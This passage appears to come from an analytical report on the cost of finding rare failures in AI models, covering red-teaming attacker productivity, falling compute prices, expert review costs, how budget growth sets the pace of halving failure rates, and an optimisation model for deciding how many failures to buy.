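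A search can follow the 1/p rule and still need few attempts per failure for a long time, because it starts from a much higher failure rate than ordinary use does. In Gray Swan's outside tests, the attackers' success rate fell only about threefold, which suggests that OpenAI's attacker had become less productive at finding failures than other attackers.

Two tasks still require work nearly proportional to 1/p. One is finding a kind of failure that nobody anticipated and that recent training did not amplify, because the developer has little to guide the search. The other is proving from ordinary use that a failure has become rare. Importance sampling can reduce the work this proof takes, but only if the developer trusts that the proposal distribution covers every important way the failure can arise.

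### Can budgets keep up?

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level. Cottier says it is unclear whether this will continue. Even at the slowest of these rates, the same budget would cover nine times as many trials each year as the year before, or about 3.2 doublings.

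A developer gets only part of that saving, because the price falls for a fixed level of ability, but the developer has to test its newest model. New models often do better when they reason for longer, which makes each trial more expensive. Cottier expects a thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

Grading may get cheaper over time, since last year's grader may still be good enough. Suppose one output in 100,000 is a failure, and running the model under test and screening its output each cost half a cent per output. The computation to find one failure then costs $1,000 on average. If the grader's price falls 9-fold while the price of running the model stays the same, the total falls to $556. However cheap the grader becomes, the total can't fall below the $500 spent running the model.

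Cheaper computation also does little to reduce the cost of expert labour. In the deployment log example, expert review accounts for $2,242 of the $2,798 cost of a failure at this rate, so free computation would save only a fifth. The pay rates in the first section, such as $60 an hour for coding evaluation, come from a single point in time and so can't show a trend, but there is no sign that they are falling anywhere near ninefold a year. To reduce the cost of expert review, developers need graders that raise fewer false alarms or can replace some of the experts.

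Even a slowly growing budget can keep the loop going as failures become rarer, just as growing traffic can. If the number of trials a developer can afford to run and check doubles every two years, and each halving of the failure rate takes twice as many trials as the last, the rate will eventually halve every two years. The loop slows toward a halt only if the growth dies away, for instance because expert hours stop increasing, traffic levels off, or the developer decides the next halving is not worth its price.

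| What the developer can afford | Time needed for each halving |
|---|---|
| Nine times as many trials every year | About 4 months |
| Twice as many every year | 1 year |
| Twice as many every two years | 2 years |
| The same number every year | Twice as long as the last |

These times assume that each halving takes the same number of failures. For the IBM product that Adams studied, each halving took three to four times as long as the last. If testing doubled every year, such a product would take 1.6 to 2 years per halving, so progress would be slower but would not stop.

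### How many failures to buy

Whether the next halving is worth its price depends on how many failures it takes, and the developer has to decide how many to buy before knowing this. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, treat this as a problem of buying under uncertainty. A company has q₀ training examples and can buy d more at a price of c each. If the model then misses its target, the company loses P, for instance because it can't sell the product. Let F(q) be the probability that q examples are enough. The company should choose the d that minimises

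c·d + P·(1 − F(q₀ + d)).

A developer that buys examples should keep buying until one more costs as much as it saves on average by reducing the risk of missing the target. The developer should also compare the result with buying nothing and accepting the loss.

Suppose the coding assistant's developer wants to halve a failure rate of one in 100,000 and has not yet collected any failures. Each confirmed failure costs $1,040, as in the first section. The developer estimates that it will need 200, with a standard deviation of 50, and would lose $1 million by missing the target.

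| Failures bought | Purchase price | Chance of falling short | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | Almost 100% | $1,000,000 |
| 200 | $208,000 | 50% | $708,000 |
| 301 | $313,000 | 2% | $335,000 |

Buying the expected number of failures falls short half the time, so the best purchase is about 50% larger. If missing the target would cost only $250,000, the best choice is to buy nothing. Buying becomes worthwhile at a break-even loss of about $305,000, compared with $208,000 if the developer knew that exactly 200 failures would be enough. For the following halving, when each failure costs $2,040, the break-even loss is about $600,000, although that halving prevents only half as many failures.

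Companies often estimate how much data they need by fitting a curve to past results and extending it. Mahmood and colleagues show that these estimates can be badly wrong. A model needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two fitted curves were each off by less than 6% at that point, yet they gave estimates of 580,000 and three million images. Because learning curves flatten out, a small error in predicted accuracy leads to a large error in the estimated amount of data.

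In their own method, they fit many curves to resampled results to estimate F, buy some data, retrain the model and then decide again. They simulated purchases for six image datasets with one, three or five rounds of buying, for a total of 18 settings. Extending a single curve missed the target more than 30% of the time in 15 settings. The new method missed it less than 10% of the time in 12 settings. When the new method met the target, average spending was at most 50% above the true minimum in 12 settings.

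Those experiments measured accuracies such as 42% or 75%, which a small test set can establish. When the failure rate is one in 100,000, measuring a single point on the curve with a standard error of 6% of the rate takes about 28 million trials. That costs $278,000 in computation, more than halving the failure rate is expected to cost. If a developer finds failures by ordinary sampling, much of this measurement is free, since 200 failures from a known number of trials give the rate to within about 7%. A developer who buys failures from red-teamers has to pay for the measurement separately.
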